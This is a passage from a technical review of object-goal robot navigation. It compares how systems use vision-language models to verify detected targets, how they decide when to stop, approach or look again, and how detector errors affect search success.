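The simplest check is a yes/no question about one picture. *ReMemNav* (Wu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) puts this question to the same VLM that made the first detection. The robot takes six pictures in a circle and joins them into a panorama. The VLM receives the panorama, the name of the target, and a list of the objects that a tagging model found in each picture. It replies with a direction to explore and says whether the target is visible. If it says yes, the system sends it only the picture from that direction and asks again whether the target is visible. The robot approaches only if both answers are yes. In one search for a sofa, the version without the second question stopped at a chair it had mistaken for a sofa, while the full system rejected the chair and went on to find a sofa.

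*FSUNav* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one VLM throughout, but splits the check into two stages. The VLM first checks whether the target is present in the whole camera image. If it is, the VLM compares a close crop of the candidate with a written profile of the target's category, visible attributes such as colour, and usual surroundings. The candidate becomes a goal on the map only if the crop matches the profile. The whole image can show surroundings that a crop may cut off, such as a living room, while the crop limits the check to one object.

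RTNav marks the candidate with a red box, and its prompt names the object that the detector may have mistaken for the target. For example, if the target is a bed and the detector has also labelled the object "sofa", the prompt asks whether the boxed object is a bed and warns that similar-looking objects may include a sofa. The VLM must answer with one word.

Fang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Nav*, check the surroundings first. Before the search, a language model lists where the target usually is and what is usually near it. A toilet, for example, is normally in a bathroom and within 2 m of a sink. The robot updates this list as it explores. Whenever the detector reports the target or a related object, the system compares the current room and the detected objects with the list, with three possible results:

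- If the room fits and related objects are present, the system accepts the detection.

- If the room doesn't fit, or none of the detected objects is on the list, the detection may be false. A VLM then receives a crop of the object, its surroundings and the expected relations, and decides whether the label is right.

- If the room and the related objects fit but the detector hasn't reported the target, the system suspects a missed detection. The VLM searches the image for the target and gives its position if it finds one.

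If the VLM rejects a detection, the system discards it and the robot keeps exploring. The design's weakness is that a look-alike in the right kind of room can pass without a visual check. For example, a sofa mislabelled "bed" fits the expected relations if it stands next to a nightstand in a bedroom. Conversely, a real bed in a living room would trigger a check, and the relations given to the VLM would count against it.

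*DRIVE-Nav* also tries to recover missed targets. If its VLM identifies the target but the detector, SAM 3, finds nothing, the VLM generates up to five other descriptions of the target for SAM 3 to search with. This feature alone raised the success rate on *HM3D-OVON* from 46.3% to 48.0%.

### Unsure answers and rejected objects

A checker also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and two of these systems have nearly opposite rules. In DRIVE-Nav, the VLM examines up to three frames as the robot approaches the candidate. It receives each frame with the candidate's outline drawn on it, along with the earlier frames, and answers "completely sure", "uncertain" or "definitely not". The system accepts the candidate immediately if the VLM is completely sure and rejects it immediately if the answer is "definitely not". If the VLM is uncertain, the system waits for another frame, and it accepts the candidate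 if the VLM is still uncertain after three.

RTNav accepts a candidate only if the VLM strongly favours "yes". The system reads the probabilities that the VLM assigns to the two possible answers and calculates

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

The robot accepts the candidate only if the VLM's probability for "yes", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no", is above 0.90. It rejects the candidate only if the result is 0.50 or less. If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the result is 0.75, so the robot does neither yet. If the candidate is more than 3 m away or runs off the edge of the image, a "yes" is only provisional. The robot then moves closer and abandons the candidate unless the VLM confirms it again within 3 m.

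The systems also differ in what they do after a rejection. RTNav stops considering an object after three rejections. DRIVE-Nav removes the candidate before it enters the object map and records its position as failed. FSUNav pauses its checks, and the pause is longer if the VLM finds no target in the whole image than if only the crop fails to match. The pauses save queries, but if the VLM wrongly rejects a scene that contains the target, the robot may move past the target during the pause.

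After rejecting a candidate, ReMemNav returns to exploration. If the chosen direction leads towards a place the robot has already visited, the VLM reconsiders it. The system's memory holds descriptions of the last ten places but no list of rejected objects, so the robot may have to reject the same object again at its next decision.

The VLM may also give an unusable reply. When Lee and colleagues reran several older navigation systems, they treated any verification reply without a clear yes or no as a yes. This kept the searches running, but it also meant that a candidate could be accepted after an unclear reply.

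### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a robot meets $k$ look-alikes before it reaches the target, and the detector alone would accept each of them with probability $q$. A checker rejects a share $a$ of these false candidates, but also a share $b$ of true targets. If nothing else goes wrong, the chance of success is

$$\bigl(1 - q(1-a)\bigr)^k\,(1-b)$$

With three look-alikes and a probability $q = 0.3$ that each causes a false stop, a robot without a checker avoids a false stop in $0.7^3$, or 34%, of searches. A checker that rejects 80% of false candidates reduces the risk from each look-alike to 0.06, so the robot avoids a false stop in $0.94^3$, or 83%, of searches. If the checker also rejects 10% of true targets, the robot succeeds in about 75% of searches.

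Here the checker helps as long as it rejects no more than 59% of true targets. But with a single look-alike and a good detector ($q = 0.05$), it lowers the robot's success rate from 95% to 89%. A checker is therefore most useful when the building has many similar objects or the detector is weak.

The formula assumes that the system judges each object once and that rejecting the true target ends the search. In practice, the robot may find another bed or examine the same one again. But repeated checks also give a look-alike more chances to be accepted. Suppose a system accepts an object after a single "yes" and dismisses it only after three rejections. If the answers were independent, a true target with a 10% chance of rejection per check would be dismissed in 0.1% of cases, but a look-alike with a 20% chance of acceptance per check would be accepted in 49%. RTNav's high threshold and its second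 check at close range reduce this risk.

### How much the check adds in practice

Three of the teams ran their systems with and without the check.

| System | Test | Success without check | Success with check | SPL without check | SPL with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMemNav | HM3D v2 | 45.9% | 56.2% | 21.0% | 21.8% |
| SR-Nav | HM3D v1 | 54.5% | 58.3% | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| DRIVE-Nav | *HM3D-OVON* | 46.3% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
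| DRIVE-Nav, with reworded descriptions | *HM3D-OVON* | 48.0% | 50.2% | 28.9% | 32.6% |

The check helps in every comparison, but the gains are much smaller than in the worked example. One reason is that a search that avoids a false stop can still fail later. *CLOSER* (Wu et al.) found that yes/no checkers cut false stops far more than they raised success.

ReMemNav's 10-point gain is the largest in the table. The system has no separate detector, so its check has to correct the VLM's first answers. The comparison also used a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, instead of the Gemini 3 Flash model that produced ReMemNav's main result of 67.8%. A stronger model would probably make fewer false detections, leaving less for the check to correct.

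SPL also changed differently in ReMemNav and DRIVE-Nav. ReMemNav's success rose by 10.3 points but its SPL by only 0.8, so its average SPL over successful searches fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Searches that continue after a rejected candidate tend to be long, and some may include a true target that the VLM rejected at first. In DRIVE-Nav, success rose by 2.5 points and SPL by 3.3. The extra successes could have added at most 2.5 points of SPL, even if each had followed the shortest possible path. The robot's routes in successful searches must therefore also have become more direct, perhaps because fewer false candidates drew it off course.

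Rejecting false detections accounts for only part of SR-Nav's 3.8-point gain, because the same module also recovers missed objects. The module raised both average precision (fewer false detections) and average recall (fewer misses), although recall for beds fell slightly.

*3DGSNav* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with success dropping by 32.81% when the VLM check was removed. Its VLM can also examine a candidate in views rendered from a 3D reconstruction. The test may have covered as few as 64 searches, since 32.81% is 21/64 to two decimal places and another reported change, 21.87%, is very close to 14/64. A test that small would make the size of the effect uncertain.

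Checking a candidate without a second model may improve success only slightly. *ERA* (2026) uses geometry and repeated views to confirm a target. Removing all of its verification steps lowered success on HM3D v2 from 70.1% to 67.6%. Most of that loss came from no longer updating the target's estimated position. Removing only the final checks before stopping lowered success by 0.3 points.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues published a comparison that isolates the effect of the check, so FSUNav's 76.2% success rate on HM3D doesn't show how much its two stages contribute. In RTNav, most failures on both HM3D tests were timeouts rather than wrong stops. The check may have prevented wrong stops, but its threshold of 0.90 could also have caused some of the timeouts by rejecting true targets.

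The choice of VLM may matter as much as the form of the check. When Lee and colleagues replaced their 9-billion-parameter VLM with a 4-billion-parameter version, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 37.8%. They present this as a test of how well the model chooses where to explore. If the smaller model also judged the candidates, poor checking may have contributed to the drop.

### When both models make the same mistake

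The 80% in the worked example has to be the share of the detector's mistakes that the checker rejects. A checker can be much more accurate on ordinary pictures, because the pictures that mislead the detector are unusually difficult.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 views of sofas, of which 100 are distant or partly hidden. The detector labels the sofa a bed in 50 of these poor views and in 18 of the 900 clear ones. If the checker judged every view, it would make the same mistake in 60 of the poor views and 45 of the clear ones, so it would be right 89.5% of the time. But it receives only the 68 views the detector mislabeled, and 50 of those are poor. Even if the two models' errors are independent within each group, the checker accepts about 31 of the 68 false detections and so rejects only 55% of them.

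Wu and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens in navigation. They trained a yes/no checker and tested it on a detector's candidates. When the view was clear, it accepted 87.4% of true targets and rejected 78.6% of other objects, close to the 90% and 80% assumed above, but it did worse during searches.

| Candidate | Accepted by the detector alone | Accepted with the yes/no checker |
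|---|---|---|
| Sofa proposed as a bed | 79.2% | 53.1% |
| Stool proposed as a chair | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Sink proposed as a toilet | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| All other confusions | 46.3% | 30.2% |

In every row, the checker removed only about a third of the false acceptances. The reduction was about the same for the first three pairs, which are unusually hard to tell apart, as for all other confusions, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain why it was so small. Poor views are a likely cause of the remaining errors. Wu and colleagues note that distant or partly hidden objects often produce confident answers, so a high confidence threshold like RTNav's may not catch these errors.

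Two answers from the same model should share mistakes more often than answers from two different models. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested this on a different task, in which a VLM has to click on the part of a computer screen that an instruction describes, and treated disagreement between two answers as a sign of error. A second call to the same model caught 17% of the mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-6.1, while a cheaper second model caught 61%. The cheaper model also raised more alarms. If a robot requires both models to agree, more false alarms would make it reject more true targets.

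Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for ObjectNav. If the percentages carried over, they would make a large difference to a robot that meets three look-alikes with $q = 0.3$:

| False candidates rejected | Avoids a false stop | Success if 10% of true targets are also rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 42% | 38% |
| 33% | 51% | 46% |
| 61% | 69% | 62% |
| 80% | 83% | 75% |

A checker that caught only 17% of the mistakes would hardly be worth having, since the robot succeeds in 34% of these searches without one.

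ReMemNav nevertheless gained 10 points by questioning the same VLM twice. This may help because the VLM sees a single view the second time, instead of six joined together. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect on screens. When a model received a close-up of the area around its first answer and chose again, errors fell by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but GPT-6.1 did not clearly improve. FSUNav's crop may help for the same reason. But a crop of a distant sofa contains no more detail than the original image, and a different model can't add detail that the camera didn't capture.

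### Delay and cost

Few teams have timed the check separately from the rest of the system.

| Checker | Where it runs | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| ReMemNav, Qwen3-VL-4B | RTX 4090 graphics card | 2.8 s |
| DRIVE-Nav, Qwen3-VL-4B | RTX 4090 graphics card | About 3 s, for up to three frames |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Remote server | 1.4 s |
| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A100 data-centre card | 0.28 s |

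The last model is larger than the first two but about ten times faster, partly because it runs on a more powerful graphics card and probably also because it outputs only a label instead of written reasoning. It needs about 17 GB of graphics memory. GPT-4o-mini needs none on the robot and costs $0.41 per 1,000 queries, so checking three look-alikes and the target would cost less than a fifth of a cent. Fang and colleagues report only the total time for SR-Nav, about 1.5 minutes per search.

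The usual benchmarks don't count the time a check takes, because the simulator waits while the model computes. Lee and colleagues built a version in which the clock keeps running and the robot has 500 seconds instead of 500 steps. Checking four candidates at 3 seconds each would use 12 seconds, or 2.4% of that time. Even if each candidate needed three checks, the total would be 36 seconds. An occasional check therefore uses little of the robot's time, and wrongly rejecting the only bed in the building would do far more harm than the delay.

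Delay becomes serious when a system runs slow models throughout the search. On HM3D v1, BeliefMapNav's success rate fell from 65.5% to 27.3% when computing time was counted. TriHelper, which includes a VLM check, fell from 52.7% to 43.7%, while Yokoyama and colleagues' system, which has no such check, lost only 1.3 points. These systems differ in many other ways, so the check may account for little of TriHelper's loss. RTNav avoids most of the waiting by running its detector, map, planner and VLM separately, so the robot can keep driving while the VLM examines a candidate.

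## Deciding whether to stop, move on or look again

Merging frames and checking with a second model both improve the robot's estimate of whether a candidate is the target, but the robot still has to decide what to do with that estimate. Suppose it is looking for a bed and has found a candidate with a 60% chance of being one. That chance is too low to justify stopping if the robot could easily find a more recognizable bed in the next room, but high enough if it is about to run out of steps. A fixed confidence threshold would give the same decision in both cases.

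### When stopping is the better bet

Let $q$ now stand for the probability that the candidate is the target, and let $r$ be the chance that the search will eventually succeed if the robot rejects the candidate and moves on. The robot should stop if

$$q > r$$

Suppose a robot looking for a bed has found an object with a 60% chance of being one. Early in the search, with most of the building unexplored, $r$ might be 0.7, so the robot should move on. Near the end, $r$ might be 0.1, so the robot should stop at the same object.

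This is why Luo and colleagues' robot skips verification for targets it first detects after 200 steps. They reason that too little time is left to look elsewhere. In other words, $r$ is so low that almost any candidate beats it.

Doing this as early as step 200 of 500 is reasonable because $r$ was probably low from the start. The robot succeeded in only 23.7% of its searches. False detections caused 45.1% of its failures, or about 34% of all searches. If all of those ended in a stop, roughly two in five of its stops were correct. By that estimate, stopping at an average candidate was more likely to succeed than continuing. Luo and colleagues chose the 200-step limit without calculating it from $r$. A robot that explores better would have a higher $r$ at step 200 and should keep checking for longer.

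$r$ also depends on how many targets the building contains. Suppose there is only one bed, and the robot never returns to an object it has rejected. Moving on can't succeed if the candidate is that bed, but if it isn't, the robot might have a 70% chance of finding the bed elsewhere. With $q = 0.6$, $r$ is then 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, and the robot should stop even early in the search. Rejecting a real chair does less harm, because most homes have several.

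The inequality counts a false stop and a timeout as equally bad, as the benchmarks do. Under that scoring, a robot on its last step should stop at any candidate within reach, however doubtful. In a real home, if a robot is sent to strip a bed, stripping the sofa by mistake may be worse than reporting that there is no bed, so the robot would need a stricter rule for stopping.

### What another look is worth

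The robot has a third choice, which is to get a better view before deciding. Suppose again that $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0.7$. A closer view gives the right answer 90% of the time, for beds and look-alikes alike, and the steps it takes lower $r$ to 0.68. If the view favours "bed", $q$ rises to 0.93 and the robot stops. Otherwise $q$ falls to 0.14 and the robot moves on. The chance of success is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.42 \times 0.68 = 0.83$$

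The first term is the chance that the candidate is a bed and the robot accepts it. In the second term, 0.42 is the chance of an unfavourable view.

Late in the search, the same look is useless because the robot would stop whatever it saw. If the look lowers $r$ from 0.1 to 0.08, even an unfavourable view leaves $q$ at 0.14, which is still higher than $r$.

| | Stop now | Move on | Look again, then decide |
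|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the search | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Late in the search | 60% | 10% | 60% at best |

Another look is worth taking only if some possible result would change what the robot does. A view that was right just 55% of the time, perhaps because it was nearly the same as the last one, would raise $q$ to 0.65 at most. That is below the threshold of 0.68 that applies early in the search, so the robot would move on whatever the result.

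Robots that follow written directions face a similar choice and often stop too soon. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the policy stopped in 34.0% of runs without making any decision within 3 m of the goal. It failed to stop in only 4.2%. *C²Nav* (2026), a system for the same task, lets the robot hold, inspect or stop. It records whether the current view and the route so far count for or against stopping. If the evidence is ambiguous, the robot uses part of a limited budget to look back. It can also recover a stopping point it rejected earlier.

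### Search as a decision process

The general framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot can't observe the full state of the world, such as where the bed is, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. Each action has a reward, which can be negative. A planner simulates possible sequences of actions and observations and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It can therefore compare stopping, moving on and looking again on the same scale.

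In *Multi-Resolution POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in 3D*, Zheng, Sung and colleagues (2020) gave a robot three kinds of action: move, look, and declare an object found. In their simulations, the robot gained 1,000 points for a correct declaration, lost 1,000 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for each move or look. They set a large penalty for wrong declarations because a robot usually needs a person, or further interaction with the object, to find out whether it was right.

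The robot divides the search region into small cubes and gives each a weight for how likely it is to contain the target. When the detector reports the target in a cube, the robot multiplies that cube's weight by $\alpha$, a setting that represents the detector's reliability. Suppose a region has 4,096 cubes with equal weights, and only the weight of the cube with the detection changes. If $\alpha$ is 100,000, one detection raises that cube's probability to 0.96. If $\alpha$ is 10, one detection raises it to only 0.002, and the robot needs five to reach 0.96. In the experiments, the robot likewise had to look several times before it was certain when $\alpha$ was lower.

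This model has two weaknesses in handling look-alikes. It counts five detections from the same spot as five independent pieces of evidence, the same mistake that makes log-odds fusion overconfident. Its planner also assumes that the detector never reports the target in a cube that doesn't contain it, so its simulations include missed detections but not false ones, such as a sofa labelled "bed". A trial on a real robot, which found three of six targets in about 15 minutes, didn't test for look-alikes either, because the targets were printed paper tags.

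A later system by the same group is closer to ObjectNav. *Towards Optimal Correlational Object Search* (Zheng, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) tested it in simulated household rooms. The robot's final action ends the search irreversibly, with a reward of 100 if the robot is right and a penalty of 100 if it is wrong. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The detector's error rates come from measurements of YOLOv5, a real detector.

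These rewards lead to a stricter stopping rule than $q > r$. Stopping is worth $100q - 100(1-q)$ on average. Suppose that continuing takes $m$ more moves and succeeds with probability $r$, and that the robot otherwise gives up without declaring anything. Continuing is then worth $100r - m$, so the robot should stop if

$$q > 0.5 + \frac{r}{2} - \frac{m}{200}$$

With $m = 20$, the robot should accept a candidate only if $q$ is above 0.75 when $r$ is 0.7, or above 0.45 when $r$ is 0.1. It should still reject a candidate with $q = 0.6$ early and accept it late. But it should now reject a late candidate with $q = 0.3$, which it would do better to accept under the benchmark's scoring.

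The system also uses easily detected objects to find difficult ones, such as a stove to find a pepper shaker. For targets that the detector recognised less than 40% of the time, the system's SPL was 42.1% higher than that of a similar planner that ignored relations between objects, and 210% higher than that of a method that always chose the best next view. These gains come from finding hard-to-detect objects and don't measure how many false stops the planner prevented.

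POMDP planners usually need more information than an ObjectNav robot has. Both systems start with a defined set of places where the target could be. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) extends the approach to homes with several rooms and lets the robot move obstructions, but it gives the robot maps of the home and photographs of the target. Planning also takes time. The 2020 system could spend up to 3 seconds on each step, or up to 25 minutes over a 500-step search.

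### Choosing where to look from

A narrower version of the problem starts when the robot has already found a candidate and needs to decide which views would identify it. Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues (2013), in *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection*, studied this with a depth camera that could move around a cluttered table. Their method allows separate costs for a false positive and a false negative. It adds the cost of moving the camera and taking another picture, then compares two options at every step:

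- Stop and choose the least risky answer. The cost is the expected cost of being wrong.

- Move to the best new viewpoint. The cost is that of the move and the picture, plus the expected cost of everything that follows.

In the experiments, each wrong answer carried a penalty of 75 and each picture a penalty of 1. If the camera's answer is 60% likely to be right, stopping has an expected penalty of 75 × 0.4, or 30, so taking a few more pictures could easily lower the total. At 99%, the expected penalty is 0.75, less than the penalty for one more picture, so the camera should stop.

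The tests used 70 simulated scenes, in which the method looked for one kind of bottle and estimated which way it faced. The table compares it with three alternatives. The "greedy" method chose the next view with the most expected information for its cost, without planning further ahead. The random and greedy methods stopped when one answer reached a probability of 60%.

| Method | Other objects accepted as the bottle | Bottles missed | Pictures per non-bottle | Total cost |
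|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | 10.1% | 32.3% | 1.0 | 31.52 |
| Random views | 7.7% | 20.9% | 5.0 | 24.82 |
| Greedy views | 5.4% | 15.3% | 5.3 | 19.29 |
| Planned views | 6.8% | 15.4% | 2.1 | 15.91 |

Moving the camera roughly halved the number of missed bottles. Planning had the lowest total penalty, even though it accepted slightly more wrong objects than the greedy method. It used less than half as many pictures to dismiss a non-bottle, so much of its advantage came from deciding better when to stop looking. With a real camera on a robot's wrist, the planned method identified 76% of bottles with the right orientation and 98% of other objects. The system had detailed 3D models of the objects it might see, which a household robot would not have.

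Velez and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot driving through a building towards a fixed goal. When its detector reports a possible door or sign, the planner weighs the extra travel of a detour against the expected penalty for wrongly accepting or rejecting the object. It maps how much observing from each nearby position should reduce the robot's uncertainty. The planner learns how strongly successive observations are correlated, whereas Atanasov and colleagues assume they are independent. After the robot takes one picture, positions close by therefore lose most of their value, which favours moving somewhere different for the next one.

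### Guarantees from conformal prediction

None of these methods can guarantee a limit on how often the robot will be wrong, because their probabilities may be inaccurate. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that can guarantee such a limit without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the cases the robot will face.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used it to stop a robot from hitting obstacles its detector had missed or outlined badly. The procedure has three steps:

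1. Collect several hundred rooms with known obstacles and run the detector from many positions in each.

2. For each room, find how far the detector's boxes must expand to enclose every obstacle from every position. This distance is the room's score.

3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top. In a new room, expand every box by that distance.

Suppose the designer has 400 rooms and wants the boxes to be large enough in 85% of new rooms. If a new room comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401 scores. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being no higher than the 341st smallest of the original scores. Dixit and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off because the 400 rooms might happen to be unusually easy.

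The second step takes the worst position in each room because the detector's output changes the robot's route, and the new route may lead to views the designer hasn't tested. A version calibrated on average performance expanded the boxes by only 2 cm, versus 73 cm for the full method. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot hit a chair in half the trials with the average version. With the full method, it stayed safe in 90% of them, above the guaranteed 85%. The guarantee didn't strictly cover these trials, because the calibration rooms were simulated. It also assumes that obstacles don't move.

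This guarantee covers missed obstacles, not false detections of a target. In principle, a designer could apply the same procedure to false stops by scoring each building by the highest confidence the detector gives to any non-target from any position. A threshold at the 85% point of these scores would then keep the robot from accepting any non-target in at least 85% of similar buildings. But if more than 15% of the buildings contained a sofa that scored 0.97 for "bed", the threshold would have to be at least 0.97, and the robot might reject most real beds. A robot that never stops would also satisfy the guarantee, so a useful method would have to limit false rejects as well.

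In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to choose routes in ObjectNav. A VLM scores each possible move, and the robot discards moves that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they ran 500 searches and, in each, found the path to the target whose lowest-scoring move scored highest. This guarantees that the threshold will keep every move on such a path in at least 70% of similar new searches. Guaranteeing a whole path is much harder than guaranteeing each move separately. If each move had an independent 95% chance of being kept, all the moves on a 20-move path would be kept only 36% of the time.

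Keeping the right path available doesn't ensure that the robot takes it. Calibration raised success on HM3D v2 by a relative 6.2%, or fewer than 12 extra successes in 200 searches. The guarantee also doesn't cover the separate VLM that decides whether the robot has reached the target, so a robot looking for a bed could still stop at a sofa.

### How CLOSER decides when to look again

CLOSER, the system that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, gives up formal guarantees and trains a VLM to recognise when a view is too poor for a decision. It replaces the stopping rule of an existing navigation system and leaves exploration and mapping alone. When the detector proposes a candidate, CLOSER works as follows:

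1. It tracks the candidate from frame to frame, so that it knows which views show the same object.

2. It stores up to four views that differ from one another. An image model turns each frame into a list of numbers, and CLOSER considers a new frame only if its numbers differ enough from those of every stored view. When the store is full, it keeps the four most varied views.

3. The VLM examines each stored view once and gives probabilities for three labels: "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

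4. A small neural network combines the probabilities from all the stored views into one verdict.

5. If the verdict is "yes", the robot stops at the candidate. If it is "no", the robot resumes exploring. If it is "uncertain", the robot moves closer, and new views go through the same steps. It abandons the approach as soon as the verdict becomes "yes" or "no".

6. If the candidate is less than 1 m away and the verdict is still "uncertain", the robot takes whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher score.

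The "uncertain" label is the main difference from an ordinary confidence threshold. Because confidence is a poor guide to whether a view is good enough, Wu and colleagues labelled the training images by how they showed the object. A view is sufficient only if it passes three tests:

- The object's outline covers at least 2% of the image.

- The outline fills at least 40% of the box around it, since a lower share suggests that something is blocking the object.

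- The object is no more than 3 m away on average.

A view that fails any test gets the label "uncertain", even if it shows a real target. A view that passes them all gets "yes" if at least 25% of the outlined pixels belong to a true target and "no" if fewer than 5% do. Wu and colleagues discarded the cases in between. The tests are crude, because a stool with thin, widely spaced legs might fill less than 40% of its box, and so fail, even in plain view.

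The training set contained 78,350 detections from 108 HM3D buildings. Poor views of look-alikes were rare, so 18,320 of the detections came from rendered images of objects such as sofas and stools, some of them partly hidden, at different distances and angles. The network that combines the views learned to let one sufficient view outweigh several poor ones, whereas averaging would dilute it.

A separate policy drives the robot towards uncertain candidates. It was trained on paths that stay as far as possible from walls, because a robot that passes close to a corner can lose sight of the object. The policy receives only the object's outline and the depth image, and it plans eight points at a time, 25 cm apart. Its inputs don't include the target's category, so it approaches a sofa in the same way as a bed.

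Wu and colleagues compared this policy with simpler ways of getting a better view. Turning on the spot led to a correct decision for 32.4% of the candidates that were uncertain at first. Driving straight at the object raised this to 61.7%, moving to one selected viewpoint to 70.2%, and the full policy to 83.6%. Only decisions made before the 1 m fallback count as correct. The full policy added less distance than any of the alternatives that moved the robot.

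### Fewer stopping errors, few extra successes

The main test used VLFM, the navigation system of Yokoyama and colleagues, on HM3D v2. Wu and colleagues gave each failed search one cause. The table's last column covers the remaining failures: searches that never detected a true target, ran out of steps with a candidate still undecided, or ended because of collisions.

| Stopping rule | Success | SPL | False stops | False rejects | Other failures |
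|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own | 63.6% | 32.5% | 19.4% | 13.8% | 3.2% |
| Yes/no check by GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Yes/no check by a local VLM | 64.4% | 33.0% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
| CLOSER without the approach policy | 65.3% | 33.6% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 10.9% |
| Full CLOSER | 66.1% | 34.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 18.2% |

The "uncertain" label alone cut false stops to 8.7%, but false rejects rose to 15.1%. Without the approach policy, the robot often left an uncertain target behind and never saw it well enough to accept it. Letting the robot move closer reduced both kinds of error, but it also raised the share of searches that reached the 1 m fallback from 4.2% to 9.8%. Of the fallback decisions on initially uncertain candidates, 19.7% were wrong.

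With the full system, false stops and false rejects together fell by 17.5 percentage points, but success rose by only 2.5. On balance, about one in seven of the searches saved from a stopping error ended in success. The ratio was similar for the other three versions, between 13% and 18%. Wu and colleagues say that some of the saved searches later ran out of time, hit obstacles or ended with a candidate still undecided, but they don't give separate counts. The saved searches may also have been unusually difficult, since a robot is more likely to meet a look-alike first if the real target is far away.

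The ratio is a rough guide to $r$, the chance of success after the robot rejects a candidate. If $r$ is near 0.14 in these searches, the robot should accept many candidates that are more likely wrong than right. The ratio may understate $r$, because it is a net figure that also counts searches in which CLOSER turned a success into a failure. Even so, CLOSER cannot adjust for a low $r$, because its decision does not depend on how many steps remain. Its fallback amounts to the stopping inequality with $r$ fixed at 0.5. A rule that combined CLOSER's output with the number of remaining steps might turn more of the avoided errors into successes, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

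A gain of 2.5 points in 1,000 searches would be weak evidence by itself, but CLOSER raised both success and SPL for all eight navigation systems it was tried with, on each of three tests. Success rose by 3.6 points on average. The gain was smallest for *ApexNav*, at 0.7 to 1.8 points, probably because it already merges views of each candidate and its look-alikes.

CLOSER still accepted 35.4% of the sofas that the detector proposed as beds and 28.8% of the stools it proposed as chairs, about a third fewer than the yes/no checker did. Some of the remaining errors occur when the tracker jumps to a similar object nearby, so the stored views show two different objects. Others involve objects that are ambiguous even at close range, such as daybeds arranged as sofas.

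### Unfamiliar buildings and a real robot

A confidence threshold that works in one set of buildings may fail in another, because the model's confidence changes with the images. Wu and colleagues compared CLOSER with a yes/no VLM that postponed its decision when its confidence was below a threshold. They chose that threshold once, on HM3D, then tested both systems on candidates from MP3D and on difficult rendered views.

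| Candidates | Poor views postponed: threshold | Poor views postponed: CLOSER | Non-targets accepted: threshold | Non-targets accepted: CLOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D buildings kept out of training | 81.4% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| MP3D | 63.7% | 82.1% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Difficult rendered views | 46.8% | 79.2% | 23.4% | 9.8% |

CLOSER's performance dropped much less. However, the comparison of postponed views is biased towards CLOSER if the test defines a poor view by the same three rules that produced its training labels. A fairer measure is how often each method accepted non-targets, and on MP3D CLOSER did so less than half as often as the threshold method. These figures count decisions about individual candidates. Wu and colleagues ran no full searches in MP3D because CLOSER had learned only six of MP3D's 21 target categories, so its effect on search success there is unknown.

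They also ran the verification part on a four-legged robot in two indoor scenes, without further training on real images. Stacked blocks partly hid a chair in one scene and an armchair in the other. In both, the verdict was "uncertain" at first and became decisive after the robot moved around the blocks. Two scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. Wu and colleagues list testing the approach policy on physical robots as future work, so the demonstration is better evidence that CLOSER can verify detections in real images than that it can drive a real robot to a better view.

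## Training detectors and policies for imperfect perception

Merging views, checking candidates and moving closer all correct a detector's mistakes during the search. Training could prevent some of these mistakes or prepare the policy to cope with them. However, Prasanna and colleagues found that the great majority of object-search systems train their policies on perfect labels from the simulator and add a real detector only for testing. This saves computation, because a policy needs many training steps and a large vision model would slow down each one.

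The drawback is that every "bed" label in training belongs to a bed, never to a sofa, so driving to the label and stopping always works.

The policy that Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán and colleagues tested with random wrong labels had been trained on perfect ones. They also tested it with other kinds of error. Small patches of wrong labels scattered over the images lowered its success rate from 76.2% to about 69%. Ragged outlines alone lowered it only to 74.5%, but patches, ragged outlines and mislabelled categories together lowered it to 64%. Of the three, the patches are probably the most like false detections, since they mark an object where there is no such object. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost success better training could recover.

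### Matching the detector to the buildings

The most direct remedy is a detector that makes fewer mistakes in the kind of building the robot will search. Wang and colleagues compared six detectors on Gibson. They used two simple rules to choose where the robot explored, so that a learned policy would not influence the result. One rule sends the robot toward the corners of the map and the other toward frontiers, both with some randomness.

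| Detector | Trained on scanned buildings? | Success, corner rule | Success, frontier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | No | 77.7% | 71.2% |
| YOLO11-XL | No | 76.0% | 69.5% |
| RF-DETR, outlines by SAM 2 | No | 77.1% | 72.8% |
| RF-DETR-Seg | No | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| RedNet | Yes, MP3D | 80.9% | 75.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | Yes, Gibson | 83.8% | 79.9% |

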